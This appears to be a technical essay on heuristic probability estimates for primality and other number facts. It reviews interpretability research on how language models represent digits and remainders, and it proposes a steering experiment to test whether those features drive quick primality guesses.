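One requirement is calibration, meaning that about 30% of the claims to which a reasoner gives a probability of 30% should be true. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. About 7.2% of the whole numbers near one million are prime, so someone who gives each of them a 7.2% chance of being prime is calibrated, but gives 999,994 the same chance as 999,991. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore also look for predictable bias, which a fast method could detect and correct. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes a similar condition for procedures that estimate mathematical quantities, which is that they should not be able to predict their own errors easily. Guessing 7.2% for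 every number fails both tests because it is always too high for numbers that end in 4.

A heuristic is a rule that improves a guess while taking far less computation than working out the answer. One example is "numbers ending in 4 are not prime." The term describes how well a rule works on a task, regardless of how a model implements it.

### From 7.2% to 31.7%

By the prime number theorem, about one in ln n whole numbers near n is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near one million, ln n is 13.8, so about 7.2% of numbers are prime. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* uses an extreme case, the number of primes between e^N and e^N + 1000N when N is one billion. Numbers in that range have more than 434 million digits, but about one in N of them is prime, so the best guess is 1,000.

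Remainders improve on this with a single formula:

P(prime, given that n passes a test) = P(prime) / P(n passes the test)

The formula works for any test that every prime of this size passes. Every prime above 5 ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and only 40% of whole numbers do, so the chance that a number with one of these endings is prime is 7.2% divided by 0.4, or 18.1%. Two-thirds of the numbers with these endings are not multiples of 3, and six-sevenths of those are not multiples of 7.

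The last column of the table gives the average squared difference between the guess and the truth (1 for a prime, 0 otherwise) over all numbers near one million, so lower is better. Numbers that fail a test get a probability of 0.

| Tests applied | Numbers that pass | Chance of being prime | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (size only) | 100% | 7.2% | 0.067 |
| Ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9 | 40% | 18.1% | 0.059 |
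| Also not a multiple of 3 | 26.7% | 27.1% | 0.053 |
| Also not a multiple of 7 | 22.9% | 31.7% | 0.049 |
| No prime factor below 100 | 12.0% | 60.2% | 0.029 |

A rough estimate of the number's size is enough. About 8.7% of numbers near 100,000 are prime, and about 6.2% near ten million, so mistaking a number for one ten times larger or smaller changes the starting guess by at most about a point and a half. The last digit matters only for whether it is 1, 3, 7 or 9, because primes are spread almost evenly among those endings. The remainders mod 3 and mod 7 matter only for whether they are zero.

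The number 999,991 is not divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7, so a reasoner who knows nothing else should give it a 31.7% chance of being prime. It is composite (17 × 59 × 997), but the guess was still sound, since about 68% of the numbers that pass these tests are composite. A reasoner who noticed that 999,991 is 1,000² − 3², or 997 × 1,003, could lower the probability to zero without any trial division.

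### When tests are not independent

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, study estimates that a reasoner may have to revise in this way. Their basic rule is that if we can estimate the chances of two events and know nothing about how they are related, we should multiply the chances. They use it to derive the density of primes itself. A number x is prime if no smaller prime divides it, and each prime p divides one number in p, so

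P(x is prime) ≈ the product of (1 − 1/p) over all primes p below x

Let d(x) be this density. When x grows by a small amount dx, about d(x) × dx new primes join the product, and each lowers the product by a fraction 1/x. This gives d′(x) = −d(x)²/x, which d(x) = 1/ln x satisfies.

The derivation gets the right formula, but the divisors aren't independent. Near one million, multiplying the factors for all primes below x gives about 4.1%, well under the true 7.2%. A composite number of this size always has a prime factor below 1,000, so once those are ruled out, larger primes add no information. Using only the primes below 1,000 gives about 8.1%, which is closer but still too high. The probabilities in the table avoid this problem because they start from the known density of primes and use only the exact share of numbers that pass each test.

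Assuming that the primality of one number is independent of another's can give badly wrong estimates. If x is near one million, the chance that x and x + 1 are both prime is zero, since one of them is even, but assuming independence gives 0.5%. For x and x + 2, the same estimate is too low. If x is prime, x + 2 must be odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Christiano and colleagues report that all the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%, to roughly 0.7%. A reasoner who tracks parity would correct the first error completely and would know that the second estimate needs adjusting.

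### The last digit of a product or a power

Some rules that take little computation give part of an answer exactly. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so 36 × 59 ends in 4 because 6 × 9 = 54. Without those digits, the best guess for the last digit would be 0, which is correct for 27 of the 100 possible pairs.

Guessing the last digit of a power also requires a remainder of the exponent. The powers of 7 end in 7, 9, 3 and 1, and then the cycle repeats. Since 100 is a multiple of 4, the 85-digit number 7¹⁰⁰ ends in 1. For any base, the last digits repeat every one, two or four steps, so the base's last digit and the exponent's remainder mod 4 are always enough. The exponent's last digit isn't always enough, since 10 and 20 both end in 0 but 7¹⁰ ends in 9 and 7²⁰ ends in 1.

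Remainders can also expose a wrong answer. Suppose someone claims that 36 × 59 = 2,134, which is exactly ten too high. The last digit is right, and so are the remainders mod 2 and mod 5. But 36 is a multiple of 3, so the product must be one too, and 2,134 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3. Checking the remainder mod 3 catches every error of exactly ten, which checking only the last digit always misses. Such errors are common in language models' arithmetic.

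### A distant digit of π

None of these properties helps in guessing a distant digit of π. The position 87,653 is odd, ends in 3 and leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, but nobody knows of any link between such facts and the digit at that position. Each digit from 0 to 9 should therefore get a probability of 10%. Bloom and Demski likewise give a probability of 0.5 that the googolth (10¹⁰⁰th) digit is odd.

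These probabilities assume that each digit makes up a tenth of π, which nobody has proved. Garrabrant and colleagues show that their reasoner's probability for a 7 converges to 10% if no fast method can pick out positions where a 7 is more or less likely. They also prove that the reasoner learns to give mutually exclusive answers probabilities that add up to 1 when one of the answers must be true. Even a reasoner with no cue can do this and make its probability for "odd" equal the total for 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9.

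An irrelevant cue makes the guess worse. If a reasoner treated the 3 in 87,653 as a sign that the digit is a 7 and raised its probability to 50%, its average penalty on such claims would be 0.25, compared with 0.09 at 10%.

### The output of a short program

A program's output can often be narrowed down without running the program. Garrabrant and colleagues give a very simple case: the sum 1 + 1 + ... + 1 is even exactly when the number of ones is even. The same reasoning works on a program that adds the squares of the numbers from 1 to 40 and prints the total:

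1. Parity: the squares of 20 of the numbers are odd, so the total is even.
2. Last digit: the last digits of ten consecutive squares add up to 45. Four such groups give 180, so the total ends in 0.
3. Rough size: 40³/3 + 40²/2, a standard approximation, gives about 22,133.

The nearest number to 22,133 that ends in 0 is 22,130, but the program prints 22,140. As in addition, knowing the last digit can correct a size estimate only if the estimate is within 5 of the answer, and this one is off by almost 7.

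The remainder mod 3 corrects the guess. A square leaves a remainder of 0 if the number is a multiple of 3 and 1 otherwise. Of the numbers from 1 to 40, 27 are not multiples of 3, so the remainders add up to 27 and the total is a multiple of 3. Since the total also ends in 0, it is a multiple of 30, and the nearest multiple of 30 to 22,133 is 22,140. The size estimate could now be off by almost 15 and still lead to the right answer.

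For other programs, a quick guess about an output bit is no better than chance. SHA-256 is a function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Christiano and colleagues treat the inputs to each of its steps as independent, which makes every output bit equally likely to be 0 or 1, like the parity of a distant digit of π. They also estimate the probability that at least one 256-bit input produces an output of all zeros. Each of the 2²⁵⁶ inputs has a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of doing so, which gives a probability of about 1 − 1/e, or 63%.

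### Which digits a remainder depends on

Some of the remainders in these examples require much more of the number than others. The last two digits determine the remainder mod 4, because every earlier digit adds a multiple of 100, which is divisible by 4. The remainders mod 3 and mod 7 depend on every digit, because no power of 10 is a multiple of 3 or 7.

| Remainder mod | Digits needed | What an earlier token contributes |
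|---|---|---|
| 2, 5 or 10 | The last one | Nothing |
| 4, 20, 25, 50 or 100 | The last two | Nothing, unless the last token has only one digit |
| 3 or 9 | All | Its own remainder |
| 11 | All | Its own remainder, added or subtracted depending on how many digits follow |
| 7 or 13 | All | Its remainder times a factor that depends on how many digits follow |

Llama 3's tokenizer splits 999991 into 999 and 991. The last token is enough to show that the number is odd, isn't a multiple of 5, and leaves a remainder of 3 on division by 4. To find the remainder mod 3, the model would have to add the remainders of the two tokens, 0 and 1. An attention head could bring the first remainder to the second token, and the model could then add the two as angles on a circle of period 3, as in the Clock algorithm. A model that reads single digits would have to combine six remainders. To find the remainder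 mod 7, either kind of model would also have to multiply, as in the earlier example of 7,387.

For primality, the easiest remainders to find are also the most useful. Ruling out divisibility by 2 and 5 requires only the last digit and multiplies the chance that a number is prime by 2.5. Ruling out divisibility by 3 depends on every digit and multiplies the chance by 1.5. Ruling out divisibility by 7 requires the most complicated calculation of the three and multiplies the chance by only 1.17.

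## Whether the known number features drive such guesses

The last digit is both the easiest and the most useful clue to whether a number is prime, and probes can read it in almost every language model. A model could therefore base its quick guesses about primes on the circles of period 2, 5 and 10 that it uses to add. For this to be true, four premises have to hold:

1. The features are present when the model reads a number in ordinary text.
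2. The model uses them for tasks other than explicit addition.
3. The guesses it makes without written working vary with the clues that the features carry.
4. Changing the features changes the guesses.

The evidence is weaker for each premise than for the one before it.

### Numbers in ordinary sentences

Numbers that are hard to judge are often long, so it matters whether a model represents the whole of a number that spans several tokens. Štefánik and colleagues inserted numbers of two to six tokens into BBC news text that appeared after the models' training or release, then tried to recover every part of each number from the activation at its last token. In Llama 3.2 1B, their sinusoidal probe identified the token just before the last with 99% accuracy. Accuracy dropped quickly for numbers longer than three tokens and was close to zero for the fifth token back.

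When Llama 3 tokenizes 7,387 as 738 and 7, the activation at the 7 therefore probably contains the 738 as well. Later layers could then compute the remainder mod 3 from that activation, though the result doesn't show that they do.

The choice of probe mattered a great deal. TunedLens, a general tool that translates activations into predicted tokens, could not recover number tokens more than two positions back, and even there it was right only about half the time. Someone who used only TunedLens would have concluded that the model forgets most of a long number. The model may therefore still represent the remainder mod 7 of long numbers, even though Fu and colleagues' probes failed to read it.

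None of these sentences was a question about whether a number is prime. But "Is 7387 a prime number?" is also an ordinary sentence, and there is no obvious reason for a model to process the number differently there. The first premise is well supported for the last digit, but for the remainder mod 3 the support depends on the model.

### Guessing when a war ended

Llama 3.1 8B uses the same neurons for sums and for dates, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's "6 plus 9" feature is active in citations and tables. The models are still adding in all of these cases, so a task without addition would better test whether they use these components more widely.

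Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied such a task in the smallest GPT-2 model. They gave it sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" to complete with two more digits. The model can't tell from the sentence when the war ended, so it should ideally spread its probability over plausible years after 1732. Across 10,000 prompts, the total probability of valid years exceeded that of invalid ones by an average of 81.7 percentage points. The probabilities fell again 15 to 20 years after the start, perhaps because the training text contains few longer wars.

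To find the responsible components, Hanna and colleagues used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes a component's output only along a chosen route. They took the replacement activations from the same sentences with a start year ending in 01. A component that normally raises the scores of years after 32 then raises the scores of all years after 01, and the model makes more mistakes.

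In this circuit, seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9 bring the start year to the final token. The MLPs in layers 8 to 11 then turn it into scores, with layers 9 to 11 doing most of the comparison. When only the circuit received the real start year and the rest of the model received 01, the model kept 89.5% of its original performance. When the inputs were swapped, the invalid years became more probable than the valid ones.

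No single neuron can make this comparison, because each neuron changes the scores in a fixed pattern that varies only in strength, while the correct pattern depends on the start year. The summed contributions of the ten most important neurons in the MLP of layer 10 roughly match the correct pattern. Groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B do addition in a similar way.

The same circuit worked for price ranges and, with a few extra components, for rising sequences of years. It also led GPT-2 to favour later years for a war that "ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17". The model had learned to apply the comparison in certain contexts and sometimes applied it in the wrong direction.

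The experiment is less clear about which number code the circuit uses. The activations that enter the MLPs lie in order of the start year, but removing the two dimensions that showed this order made little difference. Erasing the linearly decodable information about the year from the heads' output reduced the gap between valid and invalid years only from 81.7 to 64.7 points. GPT-2 must use the start year to make its guess, but Hanna and colleagues could not show that it relies on the ordered code they had found.

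*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reached a similar account of the circuit using a different tool, a transcoder in place of the MLP in layer 10. A handful of transcoder features recovered most of the model's performance, and many more neurons were needed to do the same. The main features were active for start years in a certain range and raised the scores of the years after that range.

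Features related to remainders appeared in this task only when Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder on the same GPT-2 model (*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*). In the attribution graph for a war that began in 1711, most of the influential features favoured larger numbers. One feature raised the scores of even years when the start year was odd, and it ranked 6th of 146 in its influence on the score for 20. Another raised the scores of multiples of 5.

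These features look like the parity and last-digit clues that a guess about primes would need, but the evidence is weak. The parity feature also activates strongly on "and" in "pros and cons" and "or" in "right or wrong", so it may represent opposites in general. Goodfire took its features from a single prompt and picked the clearest ones by hand. It estimated their effects on the scores from the transcoder's weights and did not ablate them in GPT-2. Parity also seems unlikely to help, since a war that began in an odd year has no obvious reason to end in an even one.

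Results from two kinds of task therefore support the second premise. GPT-2 uses a number's size to make a guess that isn't a sum, and Llama uses periodic features when it adds dates. However, in the open models that kept a running count, periodic features appeared alongside the answer but did not control it. None of these results shows a model using a remainder to judge a property of a number.

### The dispute over GPT-4 and primes

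The best-known test of primality judgements comes from a study of whether commercial models change over time. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4 correctly identified 97.6% of 500 primes in March but only 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

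However, all 500 numbers were prime. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* by testing the same models on 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite", whatever the number. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. In their view, all four versions were equally bad at the task and differed only in which answer they usually gave.

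Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers, drawn at random from 1,000 to 20,000, and compared answers with and without step-by-step working.

| Model | Accuracy without working | Accuracy when asked to work step by step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 59.6% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 51.0% | 51.1% |
| GPT-3.5, March 2023 | 50.5% | 49.6% |
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 60.4% | 76.2% |

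The June version of GPT-4 gained nothing from the instruction because it did not follow it and only answered "No". GPT-3.5 in March wrote "No" first and reasoned afterwards. For 17,077, its reasoning correctly concluded that the number is prime, but it had already answered "No".

A rule based only on the last digit would have done much better than any of the quick answers, the best of which scored 60.4% without working. There are 2,094 primes and 16,907 composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000. All the primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, while 67% of the composites are even or end in 5. Answering "prime" for every number that ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9 would therefore score 100% on the primes and 67% on the composites, an average of about 84%. Adding a check for divisibility by 3 would raise this to 91%.

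These models may have used the last digit even if their yes-or-no answers don't show it. About 10.9% of the numbers near 10,000 are prime, and 27% of those that end in 1, 3, 7 or 9. Even if such a number is also not a multiple of 3 or 7, it has only a 47% chance of being prime. A well-calibrated reasoner who used all these clues, but did not know that the researchers had made half of the test numbers prime, would therefore answer "composite" every time. This is almost exactly what GPT-4 did in June. A researcher would need the probabilities a model gives to "Yes" and "No", not just its accuracy, to tell whether it responds to the last digit.

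The March GPT-4's answers with working give a clearer hint. If the 97.6% accuracy on primes also holds in the enlarged test, the overall accuracy of 84.0% means it got about 70% of the composites right. That is close to the 67% of composites that it could rule out from the last digit alone. It almost always answered "prime" on the composites that Narayanan and Kapoor chose, which had no factor below 30. This pattern fits a model that rejects numbers ending in an even digit or 5 and accepts nearly everything else.

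The model's written steps support the same conclusion. It rejected 16,450 because the number ends in 0 and correctly found that 9,175 is divisible by 5, but it wrongly wrote that 4,323 is not divisible by 3 (4,323 = 3 × 1,441). For 19,997 it listed the primes up to 139 and then, without doing any divisions, declared that none of them was a factor. Chen and colleagues regard its logic as mostly sound in the eight cases they inspected, while Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the model only pretended to check. Either way, these steps are evidence about written answers and tell us little about what happens in a single forward pass, since a model that writes "it ends in 0" may be following a rule it has read many times.

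Later studies have used similar questions for other purposes. *Classification of integers based on residue classes via modern deep learning algorithms* (2023) asked GPT-J, LLaMA-7B and Falcon-40B how to check whether a number is divisible by each prime up to 31. This tests whether a model can state a rule, not whether it applies the rule when it guesses. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025) had language models predict whether six other models had correctly answered various questions, including whether numbers such as 443, 1,223,863 and 68,300,299 are prime. None of these three is divisible by 2, 3 or 5, so checking for those factors would not distinguish primes from composites among numbers like them.

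The third premise is therefore largely untested. The 2023 results rule out a model that answers "prime" whenever a number passes the last-digit rule, but the rule could still weakly influence the probabilities.

### Networks trained on number theory

Small networks trained directly on number theory show which remainders are easy to learn when learning them improves accuracy. Charton (2023), in *Learning the greatest common divisor*, trained four-layer transformers to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers below one million, which is the largest number that divides both. For 160 and 120, it is 40. The networks read each number as a sequence of digits in a chosen base. About 61% of random pairs have no common factor above 1, so a network that always answers 1 is right that often.

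In base 10, the network reached 84.7%, and a simple rule described nearly all its answers. It had learned a list of 13 divisors up to 100, the products of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 with 1, 5 or 25. For any pair, it gave the largest number on the list that divides both. A pair whose greatest common divisor was 15 therefore got 5, and a pair whose greatest common divisor was 7 got 1. The network had learned the divisors that can be identified from a number's last digits, but not 3 or 7.

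The results in other bases confirm that the notation was responsible.

| Base | Prime factors of the base | Accuracy | Correct divisors up to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2, 5 | 84.7% | 13 |
| 11 | 11 | 61.8% | 2 |
| 30 | 2, 3, 5 | 94.7% | 27 |
| 31 | 31 | 61.3% | 2 |
| 420 | 2, 3, 5, 7 | 96.8% | 38 |

Size made almost no difference. In base 30, networks with fewer than 300,000 parameters reached 93.3% and networks with 714 million reached 93.4%.

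Longer training did help in some large bases. In base 1000, which is similar to three-digit tokens, one network recognised the same 13 divisors for about 100 epochs of 300,000 examples each, then learned to recognise 3 within about five more. By epoch 220 it recognised 22 divisors. Training on more pairs that share a large divisor also helped, and let the best network in base 10,000 learn 7, 9 and 13. Transformers can therefore learn remainders mod 3 and 7, but they need more training for these than for remainders mod 2 and 5, which the notation makes easy to learn.

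Language models, by contrast, are not trained mainly on divisibility. Charton's result resembles Fu and colleagues' finding on addition, where the base also determined which remainders became readable. Charton's result suggests that if a language model has learned any divisibility clue for its guesses, the clue is most likely the last digit. But some larger models have also acquired readable remainders mod 3 from general text, so the notation is not the only source of readable remainders.

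In *Studying number theory with deep learning*, Lowry-Duda (2025) applied Charton's approach to two functions that are hard to compute. The squarefree indicator is 1 if no square above 1 divides the number and 0 otherwise, so it is 1 for 30 and 0 for 12, which is a multiple of 4. The Möbius function is also 0 for numbers that are not squarefree. For squarefree numbers, it is 1 if the number of prime factors is even and −1 if it is odd, so it is −1 for 30 = 2 × 3 × 5.

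In *On (not) learning the Möbius function* (2026), networks given a number's remainders after division by various primes learned to predict the squarefree indicator with some success, but they did barely better than guessing on the Möbius function.

The remainder mod 2 is enough to explain why the first task is easier. About 61% of whole numbers are squarefree, including 81% of odd numbers but only 41% of even ones. Answering "squarefree" for odd numbers and "not squarefree" for even ones is right 70% of the time, compared with 61% for always answering "squarefree". The sign of the Möbius function depends on the total number of prime factors. Remainders on division by small primes don't determine how many large prime factors a number has, and one more large factor reverses the sign. *On (not) learning the Möbius function* proves that, in the settings it covers, learning to do even slightly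 better than chance takes more than a polynomial number of examples.

Primality is an intermediate case between these two functions. Small remainders greatly improve a guess. Near one million, passing the tests raises the chance that a number is prime from 7.2% to 31.7%. But for most numbers that pass, small remainders can't show whether the number is prime.

### Changing the features during a guess

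None of the interventions described so far changed a number feature while a model judged whether a number was prime, so the fourth premise is an inference from other tasks. The nearest test for parity is Kantamneni and Tegmark's "a mod 2" task in GPT-J, where a polynomial that cannot represent parity did almost as well as the helix. The steering experiments by Feucht and colleagues are the closest in method to a direct test, and a researcher could adapt them to primes in Llama 3.1 8B.

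The intervention changes the activation h as follows:

h′ = h + (α × r × cos θ′ − c) × u + (α × r × sin θ′ − s) × v

Here c and s are the cosine and sine that the probe decodes from h, r = √(c² + s²) is the radius of the circle, u and v are the circle's two directions, θ′ is the angle of the new remainder, and α enlarges the circle. A test on primes should start with α = 1, because the tenfold enlargement that Feucht and colleagues needed could change an answer in ways that a natural activation never would.

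The experiment would have four steps:

1. Choose several hundred five-digit numbers with no prime factor below 30, half of them prime and half composite. Add numbers of similar size with each of the other last digits. Llama 3 splits all of these into a three-digit token and a two-digit one.
2. Ask "Is n a prime number?" and record the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No" before the model writes anything. If this gap is the same for all last digits, the model isn't using the clue and there is nothing to explain.
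3. Train probes for periods 2, 5 and 10 on numbers in ordinary sentences. Probes trained only on arithmetic prompts may not carry over, as Štefánik and colleagues found.
4. At the number's last token, rotate the circles to a new last digit, run the rest of the model and measure the gap again.

The period-10 circle already determines parity, so flipping only the period-2 feature of a number ending in 7 produces an activation that is even on the period-2 circle and odd on the period-10 circle. Rotating all three circles together to match the new digit avoids this contradiction. The table shows the rotations for a number ending in 7.

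| New last digit | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | What should happen to the chance of being prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | None | +144° | +72° | No change |
| 5 | None | −144° | −72° | Falls to zero |
| 2 | 180° | None | 180° | Falls to zero |

Changing the last digit from 7 to 9 or from 7 to 5 rotates the same circles by the same amounts in opposite directions, so the two changes should disturb the activation about equally. Only the change to 5 is a reason to think that the number is composite. For numbers that end in 3, the directions are reversed, since +72° on the circle of period 10 leads to 5 and −72° leads to 1. If the gap fell for 5 but not for 9 or 1, general damage to the activation could not explain it. The larger circles of periods 20, 50 and 100 also carry some information about the last digit, so the researcher would have to rotate them by matching amounts.

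Once these combined rotations have an effect, the researcher could rotate the period-2 and period-10 circles separately to see which one the later layers use.

The experiment needs three more controls. A random change of the same size would show how much any disturbance affects the gap. Asking whether n is greater than 50,000 would show whether the rotation leaves the number's size intact. The prompt "n+0=" would show whether the rotation works, since the model should now write the new last digit. Levy and Geva usually failed to get the number they intended when they moved a digit on its circle, so the model may hold the digit in more than one place. If the answer about primes doesn't change, that counts against the features only where the same rotation does change the answer to "n+0=".

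### Other explanations for a quick answer

Several possible explanations for a model's quick answers about primes do not involve the circles, and they predict different results in this experiment.

| Explanation | Gap between "Yes" and "No" before the change | After 7 becomes 5 | After 7 becomes 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles drive the guess | Lower for numbers ending in 0, 2, 4, 5, 6 or 8 | Falls | Stays the same |
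| Memorised primes | Higher for familiar primes only | Falls for familiar primes | Usually falls for familiar primes |
| Token frequency | Follows how common the number is in text | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Preference for one answer | The same for all numbers | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Digits read in another form | Lower for numbers ending in 0, 2, 4, 5, 6 or 8 | Stays the same | Stays the same |

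A preference for one answer has the strongest support in the published results and explains most of what GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did in 2023. A second test by Chen and colleagues suggests that the preference is not limited to primes. They asked how many "happy numbers" lie in a short interval. (A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1.) The June version of GPT-4, which gave only a final answer, nearly always answered 0 or 1. The circles could still play a role. The preference could set a starting probability, which the last digit then moves up or down.

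Memory probably matters most for small primes, because training text contains many lists of them. In Llama 3, each of the 168 primes below 1,000 has its own token, so the model could store in the embedding that the number is prime. Between 1,000 and 20,000, memory explains little for the 2023 models, since they gave nearly the same answer for primes and composites. Memory may explain more in newer models, which is a reason to use numbers with five or more digits in the experiment.

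Frequency is harder to separate from the last digit. Round numbers are more common in text, and every multiple of 10 is composite. A model that associates rare numbers with "prime" would therefore seem to respond to last digits even if it had no internal representation of them. The researcher could compare the model's guesses for numbers ending in 7 and numbers ending in 4 that are equally common in a large text collection. If the guesses no longer differed, frequency would be the better explanation.

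A model could also recognise the last digit without a circle. Qwen models split numbers into single digits, so the last token of 7,387 is "7", and later layers could respond to that token directly. Because there are only ten digits, responding to each one directly can produce the same answers as reading the digit from a circle of period 10. The rotation experiment would tell the two apart only if the direct response used directions outside the circle. In Llama 3, the last token of a five-digit number has two digits, so a direct response would need to cover a hundred tokens, which makes a shared feature for the last digit more plausible.

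Making the remainders easier to read would also not be enough, since the small Llama model that Barman and colleagues trained in this way still failed on longer sums. A model can have the remainders available without having learned what follows from them.

### Models that can check

GPT-J was released in 2021, and Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2024. The leading models of late 2026 are more capable, and many can reason in writing or run code. Some findings about the older models are likely to carry over better than others.

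The number codes themselves are the most likely to carry over to other models, since models as different as GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 share the spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. The way models use the codes is less certain to carry over, because GPT-J, Llama and GPT-2-XL divide the work of addition differently between layers and components. Llama's failure to take remainders mod 7, 12 and 24 on request may also be a weakness of one small model, and DeepSeek-V3 was the only model whose embeddings gave readable remainders mod 7. A larger model might therefore base its guesses on more than the last digit. Testing this with the experiment above would require one with open weights.

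Written reasoning reduces the need for a quick guess but doesn't remove it. A model that tests 7,387 for factors has to decide, for each prime, whether the division leaves a remainder. If it writes out the division, each step is a short calculation. If it only asserts the result, such as that 19,997 is not divisible by 61, the assertion comes from a few forward passes and is itself a guess. The March GPT-4 made many such assertions, including its mistake about 4,323. The same number features could influence these guesses even when the final answer looks calculated.

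A model that runs code can test a five-digit number for primality exactly, so its number features don't affect the answer. They could still affect whether it runs the code. Running it is unnecessary for 16,450 if the model is immediately confident that the number is composite, but useful for a less obvious case such as 19,997.
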